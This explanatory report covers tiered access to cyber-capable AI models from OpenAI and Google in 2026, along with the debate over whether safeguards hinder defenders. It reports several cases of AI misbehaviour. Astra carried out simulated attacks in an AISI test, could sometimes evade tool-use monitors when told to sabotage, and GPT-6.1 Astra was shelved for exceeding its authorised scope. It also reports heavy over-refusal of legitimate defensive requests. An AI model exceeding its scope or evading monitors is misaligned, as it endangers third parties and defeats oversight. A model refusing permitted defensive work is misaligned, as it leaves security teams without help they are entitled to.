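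AISI's 29.2 per cent result shows that the product's safety depends on safeguards outside the model, such as the classifiers, because training alone did not keep the model within bounds. The figure does not estimate how often Astra attacks third parties' computers in ordinary use. Most customers never give it a security task, the classifiers stay on for them, and OpenAI may have changed the model before launch.

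The result applies more closely to Blue customers, who use a model without the cyber classifiers for this kind of work. They still have some protection because OpenAI runs a separate monitor for unauthorised actions whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools. AISI's figure does not measure how many of the simulated attacks that monitor would have stopped. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade similar monitors when instructed to sabotage a task.

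The monitor also affects ordinary customers differently depending on how they reach the model. When it interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, the task stops, so a job could fail for someone using Astra inside another company's product.

### Google's Fairwind Program and Argon

Google opened its Fairwind Program on 2 September, the day before Astra's launch. Partners first got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model, inside CodeMender, a Google harness that looks for flaws, then writes and tests fixes. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reported more than 650 partners. Project Glasswing had started with about 50 and the GPT-5.6 preview with about 20.

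Flynn, a Google vice president for security, wrote that governments, operators of essential services and the makers of widely used software would get access first. He argued that this would give them time to strengthen their systems before criminals got similar tools. Anthropic had given the same reasons for choosing Glasswing's partners, but Google applied them to far more organisations from the start.

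Argon, Google's new general-purpose model, followed on 30 September. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that only selected cybersecurity partners could use it at first, through Fairwind. Google said paying API customers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan would get access next, but gave no date.

Google widened access to Argon on 13 October, according to CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities*. Developers and businesses could now pay to use it through Google's API and cloud. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that it was available to subscribers to both the Ultra plan and the cheaper AI Pro plan. Free users did not get access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

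The partners had Argon for 13 days before the paying public, as long as the GPT-5.6 preview had lasted. *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*, from the Ukrainian outlet Finance.ua, reports that Google used the period to test its safeguards further. After 13 October, vetted specialists in Fairwind kept a version of Argon with looser limits on security work. That version probably matters more to them than the 13 days, because the public still can't buy it.

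Fairwind is narrower than Daybreak in several ways. OpenAI accepts individual researchers as well as organisations into Daybreak, whereas Fairwind appears from Google DeepMind's description to be open only to organisations, which apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google permits simulated attacks with the target's consent, reverse engineering and malware analysis, but only for defence and academic research. It also forbids the kind of resale that OpenAI allows some Daybreak members.

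CoinGape's article shows that Google had a model card for Argon by the October launch. The public had waited three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. Argon customers could at least read Google's account of its safety tests before deciding whether to adopt the model.

Engadget reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had found that Argon matched Astra on a combined index of tests at 60 per cent of the cost per task. That figure used introductory prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Google planned to double after 30 November. If nothing else changed, the same tasks would then cost about 20 per cent more on Argon than on Astra.

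### GPT-6.1, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2

In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI did sell a cheaper model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

Tiered access offers little protection against a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI can vet customers to keep a model away from criminals, but the model could exceed its instructions just as easily when an honest customer, such as a hospital, uses it. Approved security teams would be especially at risk because they use models with fewer safeguards and often give them access to sensitive systems. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore more suitable than a release to trusted partners.

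On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. NDTV reported that a few Daybreak Red customers got access first and that OpenAI planned to offer the model to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. OpenAI also opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer on 5 November, so some approved customers had apparently waited almost three months for it.

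OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI also said the model outperformed GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra did not refuse. Red customers were therefore getting a model that was more capable at security work and refused less often. OpenAI tightened identity checks and added more monitoring for the new model.

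OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. At that price, a criminal group with a comparable model could afford to look for a few flaws.

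Reports differ on how many of the flaws had been repaired by then. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the software's owners had patched all of them. NDTV says that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. NDTV's account is more plausible because maintainers had been slow to work through the flaws that Anthropic's models found.

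OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Rojas (2026) reports that Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and API developers got both models that day.

Both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. In September, OpenAI had given its first Critical model to Daybreak organisations before anyone else. Eleven weeks later, it released both new models to all these paying customers at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends one of the models for everyday work. The new models restricted some high-risk security requests, and OpenAI planned to support approved defensive research through Daybreak.

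OpenAI seems to have decided that its safeguards could now protect a Critical model without a period of selected access. Two and a half months of experience with Astra could justify this. But defenders lost their head start, since the public and the security teams now got the default version on the same day. Any remaining advantage would have to come from the versions with lighter safeguards.

### Whether the limits hold defenders back

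Defenders were complaining well before Astra that frontier models often refused their requests, as Axios reported in August. An architect at the security company Illumio thought Daybreak Blue would close a gap exposed by the Hugging Face attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. The people responding to that attack had been unable to rely on frontier models for help.

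Some researchers say Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA summarises. The earlier experiment with Llama 2 showed that removing safeguards from downloaded weights is cheap.

In OpenAI's own test, Sol with Blue access refused 98 per cent of advanced requests, which supports part of the complaint. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said that in under a day GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish this praise, so it may not be typical, but it suggests that a team without Red access can miss a great deal.

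Suppose an engineer at a hospital learns of a possible flaw in its booking system. The default version of Larch will explain the flaw and write a repair but will not write an exploit. The refusal hardly affects her if she can install the repair in five minutes, but if installing it means shutting down the system for a night, she first needs to know whether an attacker could use the flaw. An attacker with an unrestricted open-weight model can at least try to write the exploit.

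The engineer, however, can download the same open-weight model as the attacker. The limits on Larch therefore do not leave her with worse tools, but they deprive her of the lead that a better model would have given her. How much she loses depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at the task. Flynn, who was promoting a competing product, makes the reasonable point that smaller open-weight models can perform poorly on complex repairs and require security teams to build their own software around them. This weakness hinders attackers less, since they need only one usable flaw and do not have to write a repair that leaves everything else working.

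OpenAI replies that defenders who need more can apply for Red, and that careful vetting is necessary because models with reduced safeguards carry greater risks of misuse and misbehaviour. The company admitted that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended, including for work unrelated to security, and promised to adjust them. Google replies that any of its cloud customers can use CodeMender with publicly available models. It also says it will work with leaders of the open-weight community on balancing access and security.

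These are good answers for an organisation that passes vetting quickly, but weaker ones for a small team that applies for Red during an attack and has to wait for approval. OpenAI and Google could reduce that problem by approving emergency responders before they need a less restricted model.

Astra can do things that weaker open-weight models cannot, even without safeguards, so the existence of those models does not justify removing every limit. But once open-weight models can do a task well, refusing it in a closed model mostly inconveniences defenders. Developers could regularly test the best open-weight models with safeguards removed and relax their own limits on the tasks those models already do well. Anthropic had made a similar comparison with other models in its defence of Fable 5.
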